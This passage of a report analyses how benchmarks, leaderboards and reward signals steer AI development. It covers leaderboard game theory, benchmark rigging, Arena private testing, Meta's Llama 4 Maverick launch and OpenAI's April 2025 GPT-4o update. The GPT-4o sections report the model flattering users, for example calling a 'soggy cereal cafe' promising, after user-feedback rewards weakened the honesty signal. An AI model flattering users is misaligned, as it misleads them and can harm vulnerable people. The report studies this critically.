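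The proof concerns a machine that pursues its objective relentlessly, whereas companies also have to consider their reputations, the law and their employees' opinions. But a field can optimise for a score even if no one in it sets out to. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, point out that language models are optimised in two ways. Training adjusts each model to predict text. Researchers and companies then compare models on benchmarks, develop the ones that score well and drop the others. Chemla and Nefdt compare this second process to natural selection and call benchmarks "implicit objective functions". A developer who never looked at a benchmark during training could still be building on a design that survived because of its scores.

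### When the loss shrinks or disappears

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second assumption fails if work on one attribute also improves another. For example, teaching a model to check its own code might also make it more honest about its mistakes. Suppose each unit of coding work (x) improves safety as much as k units of safety work (y). The true value is then √x + √(y + kx).

If k is 0.1, a team that spends all 10 units on coding produces a value of 4.16, while the best possible split produces 4.59. Even this small side effect reduces the loss from 1.31 to 0.43. Once k reaches about 0.38, spending everything on coding is the best choice, and the incomplete score causes no loss. If k were negative, meaning that coding work made the model less safe, the result would be worse than in the original example.

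Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, include side effects like these when they adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to benchmarks. In their version, a lab divides its spending between activities such as pretraining, which is the initial training on large amounts of text, and fine-tuning on example answers. Each activity can affect several test items. They summarise these effects in a table of numbers, M. If item j has weight vⱼ in the score, the lab's response to that weight changes its expected result on item k by

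Mₖⱼ × vⱼ.

If Mₖⱼ is positive, item k improves even if it has no weight of its own. It stays the same if Mₖⱼ is zero and gets worse if Mₖⱼ is negative.

Haupt and colleagues also work out the weights that would be best for society. For a single item that affects no others, the best weight is

v = w × m / (m + rs)

where w is how much people value the item, m is how easy it is to improve, s is how much results vary by chance, and r is the lab's dislike of risk. An item with m = 4 and rs = 1 should get 80% of the weight that its value alone would suggest. With the two numbers swapped, it should get 20%, because a cautious lab will not put much work into something that is both expensive to improve and unpredictable. A plain average ignores all this and gives every item the same weight.

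Haupt and colleagues then estimated the resources needed to improve each test item, using versions of a small model with 4 billion parameters that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Fine-tuning on examples needed the fewest resources for half of the items. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, needed the fewest for about a third, and more pretraining for only 14%. They conclude that a plain average would steer labs towards items that fine-tuning can improve and away from those that need better pretraining. So even a score that leaves nothing out can shift effort. The estimates could be quite different for today's leading models, which are far larger.

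The study did not measure all the side effects between items, so it can't be used to tell whether k is large or small for a pair like coding and safety. Correlations between benchmarks can't be used to tell either, because they fit both Epoch AI's "deep" world, where the side effects would be large, and its "contingent" world, where they could be close to zero. Correlations between safety and capability vary widely between studies, so for safety it would be risky to assume that k is high enough to make an incomplete score harmless.

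Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that raising an incomplete objective makes people better off if the system has to keep the omitted attributes constant. A gate, or minimum requirement, works similarly. If the AI team has to spend at least 3 units on safety, it will put the other 7 into coding, for a score of 2.65 and a true value of 4.38, only 0.09 below the even split. However, someone has to be able to check whether the team did the safety work, and safety may have been left out of the score because it is hard to measure.

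They also consider changing the objective as the system works. At each stage, people choose the attributes that would add most to their well-being per unit of resources, let the system improve those for a while, and then choose again. This helps as long as the system doesn't waste resources and people can update the objective before the system has changed too much. New versions of a benchmark could do the same if their designers kept adding whatever developers had neglected. Replacing easy coding tests with hard ones would not have this effect.

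### Competing for rank

The AI team in the example has no competitors. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) describes several developers who compete for places on a leaderboard by training on the test task. A developer might write practice data in the benchmark's format or tune a model with feedback that resembles the benchmark's marking scheme, much as a student works through old exam papers. Benchmark rules often don't forbid this training, and outsiders find it hard to detect.

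The players are a leaderboard designer and the developers, and the game has three stages:

1. The designer picks a benchmark and announces how much standard training on the task, Δ, every model will receive before the test. On a conventional leaderboard, Δ is zero.
2. The developers, who know how capable each other's models are, decide at the same time how much extra training on the task to do. Developer i chooses an amount eᵢ.
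3. The designer tests and ranks the models. A model's score depends on its underlying capability θᵢ and its total training on the task, eᵢ + Δ. Each developer receives a reward for its rank, minus the cost of its extra training.

The designer cannot observe θ but wants the final ranking of the models to follow it, at the lowest cost. Chen and colleagues assume that the more capable of two models scores higher after the same training, that extra training has diminishing returns, and that catching up does not get easier for weaker models at higher scores.

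Suppose model A is slightly more capable than model B, first place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and the extra training needed to overtake costs 1. If neither developer does extra training, B's developer can spend 1 and win 10. But then A's developer will want to do a little extra training to retake the lead. If it does, B's developer would have been better off spending nothing. And if B's developer spends nothing, A's developer doesn't need to spend anything either, which brings them back to the start.

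In a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, each player makes a definite choice and none would want to change theirs alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the game has no such equilibrium if, for any two neighbouring models on the leaderboard, overtaking costs less than the higher place is worth. If overtaking costs at least as much as it gains everywhere on the leaderboard, there is an equilibrium in which nobody does any extra training. They also prove that any equilibrium must rank the models in order of capability. The greater danger is therefore that the leaderboard won't settle and developers will keep spending money to swap places, rather than that it will settle on the wrong winner.

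The theorem in *Leaderboard Incentives* is narrower than the paper's abstract, which says that current benchmarks create games in which no Nash equilibrium exists. The result depends on the gaps between models and the value of each place on the leaderboard, and it does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random. It is most likely to apply where scores are close together, as on old benchmarks that have become too easy or very hard ones on which every model does badly. It plausibly also applies to the top of SWE-bench Verified, where most of the leading systems were too close to separate.

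The proposed remedy is tune-before-test, which Hardt recommends for language-model leaderboards. The designer gives every model the same extra training on the task before testing. If there is enough of this training, any further training adds very little. Chen and colleagues tested this on five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, using Winogrande, a benchmark in which models work out what a pronoun refers to. A developer would need only 18 extra training steps to change the ranking if the designer gave the models no training first, but at least 384,668 if the designer gave each model 3,000 steps.

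The researchers extrapolated that last number by fitting curves to runs of up to 3,000 steps and extending them more than a hundred times further. They also compared models from a single family and used size as a proxy for capability. Even if the true number were a tenth as large, though, overtaking would still take far more training than before. The remedy also requires the designer to pay for the training and find a way to fine-tune every model, which is difficult if a company won't release its model's files. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test may then measure how well a model adapts to new training as well as what it could already do.

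Tune-before-test would not have helped the AI team either. Even if a coding leaderboard used it and ranked models perfectly by coding ability, developers would still have no reason to work on safety. Tune-before-test might free up some of the effort they now spend practising for the test, but they could spend that effort on improving coding ability.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies developers who divide their investment between several capabilities and care about the share of comparisons they win. A small improvement then brings a small reward, whereas in Chen and colleagues' game a tiny lead can bring a whole prize. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish strongly enough, so competition need not become an endless race. Developers with similar strengths tend to end up with similar models,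 but those with different strengths may specialise. In one example, coding and mathematics count equally and each developer is four times as productive in one as in the other, so each invests only in its better subject.

Raman and colleagues also looked at ratings from Arena and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, but kept their particular strengths. The top of the ranking became more crowded, and usage spread across more developers. Some of the catching up could be statistical, since a model that scores unusually badly by chance will tend to do better next time. Still, the persistent differences suggest that a shared leaderboard doesn't have to make models interchangeable. Unscored objectives could still be neglected, because in this theory a capability with zero weight attracts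 investment only if it helps with something that is scored.

### How many tasks a developer would need to target

Most leaderboards combine many tasks, so a developer who wants to reach the top has to decide which ones to train for. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat this as a form of election fraud, in which including a task's test data in training is like bribing a voter. For each model on a leaderboard, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to take first place. These are the medians across all the models:

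| Aggregation rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate in both cases. Suppose a model scores 40% on each of 24 tasks and beats half of its rivals on each one, while the leader averages 70% and beats 95% of its rivals. To match the leader's average score, the model needs another 24 × 30 = 720 points in total. Training on a task raises its score there to 100%, a gain of 60 points, so 12 tasks are enough. To match the leader's mean win rate, it needs another 24 × 45 = 1,080 points, and each task it trains on adds at most 50, so it needs 22 tasks. A perfect score on one task is 30 points above the leader's average, but a perfect win rate is only 5 points above the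 leader's, so under mean win rate a few excellent results can't make up for many ordinary ones.

Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never harms results elsewhere. Real developers would probably need to train on more tasks, or might fail altogether. The researchers also prove that finding the set of tasks that requires the least training under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every possible leaderboard. This offers little practical protection, because they easily found exact answers for both benchmarks with ordinary software.

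The medians describe typical models, but most of the 4,507 models on the BIG-Bench Hard leaderboard had no realistic chance of coming first. Models that are already close to the top are a greater concern for a leaderboard's designer. Under the arithmetic mean, only about 1% of the models (roughly 44) could take the lead by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 0.5% (roughly 22) under mean win rate. The share under pairwise majority was 0.33%, so mean win rate was not the most resistant rule for these contenders. On MMLU, the shares were 14% for the mean and 5% for mean win rate, but that leaderboard had only 22 models, so the difference was between three models and one.

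Adding a model can also reverse the order of others under mean win rate, though not under the arithmetic mean. A developer could enter a second model that beats a rival on several tasks but always loses to the developer's own best model. This would lower the rival's win rate and give the developer's best model another win on every task. The robustness figures were calculated for a fixed list of models, so they don't cover this kind of manipulation.

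HELM's designers first used mean win rate because averaging their tests' different metrics would not have made sense. In 2025 they used the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, partly because win rates depended on which models were compared and partly because small differences in scores could change win rates too much. Gordienko and colleagues' results are a reason to reconsider the mean score, but not a decisive one, because the better choice depends on whether developers find it easier to train on more tasks or to enter more models.

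A designer could get some of both advantages by calculating every win rate against a fixed panel of older models. New entries would then not affect each other's results, and a developer would still need to do well on most of the tasks. But the panel would need replacing fairly often, because once the leading models beat every member on nearly every task, their win rates would all be close to 100% and the leaderboard could no longer separate them.

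## How scores direct work inside AI developers

Models of incentives can predict which tasks developers will neglect, but not what a particular company did. Developers rarely publish how they choose training data or decide that a model is ready, so most of the evidence comes from company statements, leaked memos, interviews with staff and one large outside audit. This evidence mainly concerns Meta, OpenAI and Cohere in 2025, and more of it is about Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, than about any conventional benchmark.

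A score can influence a model at six points: the choice of training data, the reward signal in training, the choice among finished versions, the targets that managers set, the decision to release, and the announcement. Some of these are much better documented than others.

### Training data and reward signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on examples of ideal replies. They then used reinforcement learning, with software rating each reply. The rating combines several reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

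The rating is therefore a kind of composite score, and its weights matter for the same reason as a leaderboard's. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The company's main signal rates an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and a signal from users' feedback rates the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

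0.6w > 0.3(1 − w),

which means when w is above one third. An increase from 30% to 35% would reverse what the model learns, even if nobody had touched the main signal.

OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives each reward signal in training. In an April 2025 update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

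Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before then. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report based partly on unnamed people who worked on the model. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this signal improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on Arena, it did far better than expected.

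Engineers kept relying on the signal because the model did well with users, even though some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. The Arena leaderboard and ChatGPT's usage figures were both signs of that success, so the report doesn't establish how much the leaderboard mattered by itself.

Meta used internal measurements to help decide which data went into training. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it used its own models to judge how difficult its fine-tuning examples were. It discarded more than half of them as too easy when training Llama 4 Maverick, and 95% when training Behemoth, a much larger model. During reinforcement learning, it kept testing Maverick and retained only prompts of medium or high difficulty. Meta also fed results from safety testing back into training.

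It is harder to find out whether developers train on material from public leaderboards. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much they could gain by doing so. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times and changed only the share of examples that came from Arena:

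| Share of Arena examples | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The win rate measures how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred a model's answer to that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Singh and colleagues treat the results as a sign of overfitting because the gain on ArenaHard did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But the model trained on the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data improves performance on Arena-style prompts, but much weaker evidence that it harms other kinds of performance.

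LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that ArenaHard cannot show what would happen on Arena because it uses no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation is for models in general, and it might be lower among models trained specifically on Arena prompts.

Developers with access to recent prompts can prepare for future ones, since people often ask the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies use such data, either directly or to decide what other data to collect. They infer this from the rewards for ranking highly, not from any company's training records.

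### Choosing among private versions

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions, each better at some tasks than others. Singh and colleagues write that the final choice is often a compromise between many tests, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard like Arena can be the deciding factor. Several of them work for a developer, so their account is useful evidence of how companies choose, but they don't identify a model that a company picked for this reason.

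Arena let developers test unreleased versions under code names. To measure how much they did this, Singh and colleagues combined about two million battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, in which they asked each anonymous model who had made it. On the main leaderboard, they found 27 private versions from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard.

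These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. The three months also ended just before Meta launched Llama 4, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much more Meta tested than companies that launched models at other times of year. In an abstract for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not name the provider with 27 versions, but adds that the provider made one model public, which ranked second.

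Testing many versions of a model raises the best score partly through luck, as trying many small changes can in speech recognition. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average. LMArena estimates 11 points for the same number of versions and votes, and notes that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

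The other part of the gain comes from real differences between versions, and new votes do not remove it. If the versions' true ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, an invented figure, the best of 27 would be about 60 points above their average. The result depends almost entirely on that figure.

Singh and colleagues' simulations have the same weakness. The researchers report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures can't be right under the same assumptions, because testing more versions can't lower the expected maximum. LMArena's criticism that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily seems fair.

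In a test on LMArena's live site, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replies that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, as one would expect. The margins for the two different versions overlap only slightly, so some of that gap is probably real, but two pairs are too few to estimate the typical gain from submitting more than one version.

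LMArena also argues more broadly that any lasting improvement in rating must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This argument holds if "best" means the version whose answers voters prefer. But a developer with two candidates might release the more popular one even though the other makes fewer factual errors. Users would then get the less accurate model even if its Arena rating measured popularity perfectly, so neither side's estimate of rating inflation addresses this problem.

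The two sides also disagree about how often Arena showed each company's models. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Private versions also bring in more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

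LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users prefer that, and puts the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. The two sides differ little on the numbers, so the question is whether a public leaderboard should give more data to companies that are already ahead.

Access to private testing is also disputed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider could take part if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

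Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many versions a provider could test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead planned to disclose that providers may test several versions, to mark retired models, and to label some scores "provisional". The label would apply if a provider had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. This should correct scores that were high by chance, but it would not stop developers from choosing the version voters like most, a practice LMArena regards as a benefit.

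### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, Meta claimed "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited an Arena rating of 1417 as support. The rating belonged to "an experimental chat version", which Meta did not release. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

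Meta had disclosed, in a few words, that the ranked model differed from the one it released. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the ranked model's label also described it as optimised for conversation. But many users assumed they could download the model in second place. This was an easy mistake, because the announcement used that model's score as evidence that the downloadable model was good value for money.

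On 8 April, the blogger Willison (2025) quoted Arena as saying that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the released version, and said it was updating its rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible. It gave its specific plans for provisional scores later, in its reply to Singh and colleagues.

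The published battles suggest that the customisation made the ranked model's answers consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). AI News reports that the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. Arena ranks can exaggerate small differences in preference, but most readers saw mainly the rank.

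Meta's and Arena's statements show that Meta tuned a version for voters and used its rating in the launch. One can only infer that this version was one of the 27 that Singh and colleagues found, and that Meta chose it because it had the highest rating. The dates fit the first inference, since the private tests were in March and the ranked model's name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, seems to contain the date 26 March.

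Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave the Financial Times a less charitable account. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Suppose one version of a model scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 and 80. A company that reports each version's better result can advertise 80 on both, although neither version scores 80 on both.

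LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved in the release and sidelined the company's generative AI organisation. In June 2025, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. He went on to run a new Meta laboratory for the company's most advanced models.

The evidence that the Arena score caused the reorganisation is weak. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun had been almost entirely uninvolved in Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements about research and management. Llama 4 had also been poorly received, which would have given Meta a reason to reorganise even if it had never submitted a model to Arena.

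### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o later that month is a better-documented example of a company weighing several results before a release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidate versions and OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. It then A/B tested these on some of its users, giving different versions to different groups and comparing the results. The version that did best was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

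Before the release, OpenAI had these kinds of evidence about the update:

| Evidence | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | HH was among the top candidates | The tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests | Users liked it | The measures were ratings, preferences and usage |
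| Experts' conversations with the model | Some felt that it was slightly off | The doubts had no number attached and were not a formal reason to stop |

OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well, and has since called this "the wrong call". It began the rollout on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they said. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

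The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, managers knew that people with relevant expertise had doubts, but they gave more weight to the A/B tests.

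This case counts against the idea that several separate results would solve the problem of a single score. OpenAI had several results that did not all agree, and managers still had to decide how much each one counted. They gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to an unfavourable judgement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of giving hard-to-measure work to separate staff was partly in place, because one team looked after the model's tone, but that team could not stop the release by itself.

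A/B tests of this size are also poor at detecting rare but serious harm, even when they are large enough to measure popularity. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how many of these people became ill because of ChatGPT. At that rate, if each version in a test had 10,000 users, about 7 people in each group would show such signs. If a new version raised the number to 10, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance, whereas a rise in approval from 50% to 53% would be unmistakable.

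OpenAI also said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who enjoys a compliment on the first day might want accurate advice a month later, or might become dependent on compliments.

The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. This time, OpenAI thus knowingly accepted some sycophancy to keep those gains. Judging by the dates, GG was probably also the version that had just reached second place on Arena, as Willison (2025) noted on 27 March.

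OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback. It would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good
- give more weight to experts' conversations with a model
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release
- describe the known limitations of even small updates.

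The second change is the most important, because it would let a qualitative concern stop a popular model. According to Low's reprint of the Journal report, OpenAI also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

### Usage targets after the rollback

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because colleagues cared about impressive research and did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Staff could follow the number of daily users on internal dashboards, and at staff meetings the company celebrated GPT-4o's contribution to growth.

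For a while after the rollback, OpenAI worked harder on the objectives it had neglected. In the spring, it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more resources to the problem. GPT-5, released in August, was less agreeable, and outside experts found that it handled mental health problems better than GPT-4o. In October, the company said further changes had cut by 65% the share of replies that fell short of its mental health guidance.

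Many users disliked the new model's colder tone, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Turley declared another "code orange", this time over competition. According to employees who saw the message, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo is unusually direct evidence of a numerical target, but the reporting doesn't show how managers divided the goal between teams or whether anyone's pay depended on it.

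Altman's "code red" memo of early December is the clearest evidence that a public leaderboard can become a target. Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on Arena the previous month. Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". As an example of what he wanted, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

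OpenAI had other reasons for the memo besides the Arena leaderboard. Google's Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, Anthropic had moved ahead among corporate customers, and OpenAI had large computing contracts to pay for. According to Fortune (2025), Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, publicly explained the alert as a way to make the company focus. The leaderboard may have been as much a convenient sign of competitive trouble as a cause of the change in strategy.

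The likely effect on users is more disputed. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets the memo as a decision to increase engagement even if this makes models more sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback, and a spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced such feedback with expert review and safety systems. Executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, before its release. That decision is consistent with Futurism's concern about competitive pressure, but it is not evidence that GPT-5.2 was more sycophantic.

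The next complaints were about the opposite problem. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model's remaining users protested, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold. They made up 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, so retiring the model was unlikely to reduce the usage figures much. The decision shows that OpenAI would disappoint devoted users, but it is a weak test of whether the company would give up much growth for safety.

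### Private tests and public scores

Developers have better ways to judge their models than waiting for a public ranking. OpenAI used private tests to choose the candidates for the April update, and it does not mention Arena in its account of the release decision. Meta wrote that the hardest part of training Maverick after the initial stage was balancing images, reasoning and conversation, which suggests that its engineers had several objectives.

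OpenAI also kept investing in reasoning models, which take longer to answer and can be less useful for everyday tasks such as drafting an email. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, pushed hard for them, while other executives wanted more resources for ChatGPT. This disagreement would have ended much sooner if a single popularity score had directed the whole company.

Public scores may therefore matter more to marketing than to engineering. The Llama 4 case fits this explanation well. Meta used a version that ranked second on Arena in its announcement but gave developers a different one. If Arena had directed the product's design, Meta would presumably have released the version that ranked second. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a critical commentary on the launch, calls the Arena rating the launch's flagship result. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the rating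 as a marketing claim and separates it from the benchmark tables in Meta's technical documentation.

Even a score used for marketing takes some engineering work. Meta had to tune the experimental version, and it apparently prepared dozens of others for Arena. Nobody outside Meta knows how much staff time or computing power this took. It could have been a small part of the Llama 4 budget, particularly if most versions differed only in the last stage of training.

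OpenAI's public and private measures were harder to separate, because its internal "win rate" was based on comparisons much like Arena's. The company also trained on the same kind of preference, which one person who worked on the model told the Journal made it possible to "max out the score". A developer that relied on a private measure like this could end up with a sycophantic model even if it ignored every public leaderboard.

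Private tests are an advantage only if they cover what public scores leave out. OpenAI's tests went well beyond Arena and included mathematics, coding and personality. But in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its own rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

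## How buyers, investors and regulators use scores

Most buyers cannot see a developer's private tests or try every model on the market, so public scores are an obvious place to start. People used benchmarks to choose computers long before they used them to rank language models. According to a 1985 history by Lewis and Crews, cited in *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), public bodies relied heavily on standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly. Private companies cared more about profit and might accept cheaper, less rigorous tests.

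A computer speed test measures something the customer is paying for. A language model's score is usually less closely related to the job the buyer has in mind, so the kind of decision it has to support matters more.

### Guides and certificates

In *Compass and certificate*, an essay from Stanford AIMS Lab, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a score. A developer can use it as a guide to whether a new version is better than the last one, which requires the score to put the models in roughly the right order. Someone else may treat it as a certificate that the system is good enough to use, which also requires the level of the score to be meaningful.

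Suppose a benchmark measures how often models refuse to help plan a poisoning, and the top three models refuse 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The ranking helps a developer who wants to know which safety training works best. But the top model would still help with one in five of these requests, so its rank doesn't mean it is safe to release.

As Hardt observed, rankings often carry over to new data even when accuracy does not. In an experiment Koyejo describes, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. A buyer who required 80% accuracy might have accepted a model that scored 85% on the old test but would have scored only about 71% to 74% on the new one. A buyer who just wanted the best available model would have chosen well with either test. Rankings of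 language models may be less reliable because some models have been trained more on the test task than others.

The two uses also differ in who is affected by a mistake. A developer who misreads a score used as a guide may waste a training run. If a score used as a certificate wrongly lets an unsafe system through, the people harmed usually had no say in the test.

### When the second-ranked model is the better buy

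*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses the economic idea of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product, to explain why even an accurate ranking can mislead a buyer. It treats both the user and the leaderboard as consumers of models, so the leaderboard's ranking can be treated as a list of preferences and compared with the user's.

Any gain in accuracy benefits users, but it improves a model's leaderboard rank only if the model overtakes another. Users also have to pay for a large model and wait for a slow one, but most leaderboards don't account for expense or speed. Users are also harmed when a model fails on unusual inputs or works worse for some groups of people, but these failures affect its rank only if the test covers those cases.

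For example, suppose a company wants to sort 100,000 emails a month. The expected cost of each email is

p + (1 − a)c

where p is the price of processing it, a is the model's accuracy and c is the average cost of a mistake. The accuracies below come from an illustration by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, and the other figures are invented.

| | First-ranked model | Second-ranked model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
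| Price per email | 3 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Processing per month | $3,000 | $500 |
| Mistakes per month | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of mistakes at 20 cents each | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total per month | $4,000 | $2,500 |

The second-ranked model saves $1,500 a month. It costs 2.5 cents less per email and makes 5 more mistakes per hundred emails, so it is the cheaper choice as long as the average mistake costs less than 50 cents (2.5 cents / 0.05). If its developer raised its accuracy to 94%, the company would save another $800 a month, but the model would still rank second.

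The result also depends on rare, expensive mistakes. If one mistake in a thousand is a missed legal notice that costs $1,000, the average mistake costs $1.20 instead of 20 cents. The first-ranked model would then cost $9,000 a month and the second-ranked one $12,500. This assumes that the same share of each model's mistakes is serious, which the company can't tell from the accuracy figures.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that leaderboards discourage developers from building light models of middling accuracy. On SNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, most of the submitted models were large and scored over 85%. But they acknowledge that developers build cheaper models anyway because customers want them. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the original model and kept 97% of that model's language understanding. Their paper explains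 well why leaderboards reward different models from the ones customers want, but it doesn't measure how many useful models this has prevented. Some leaderboard companies, such as Artificial Analysis, have begun to publish costs.

### How practitioners choose models

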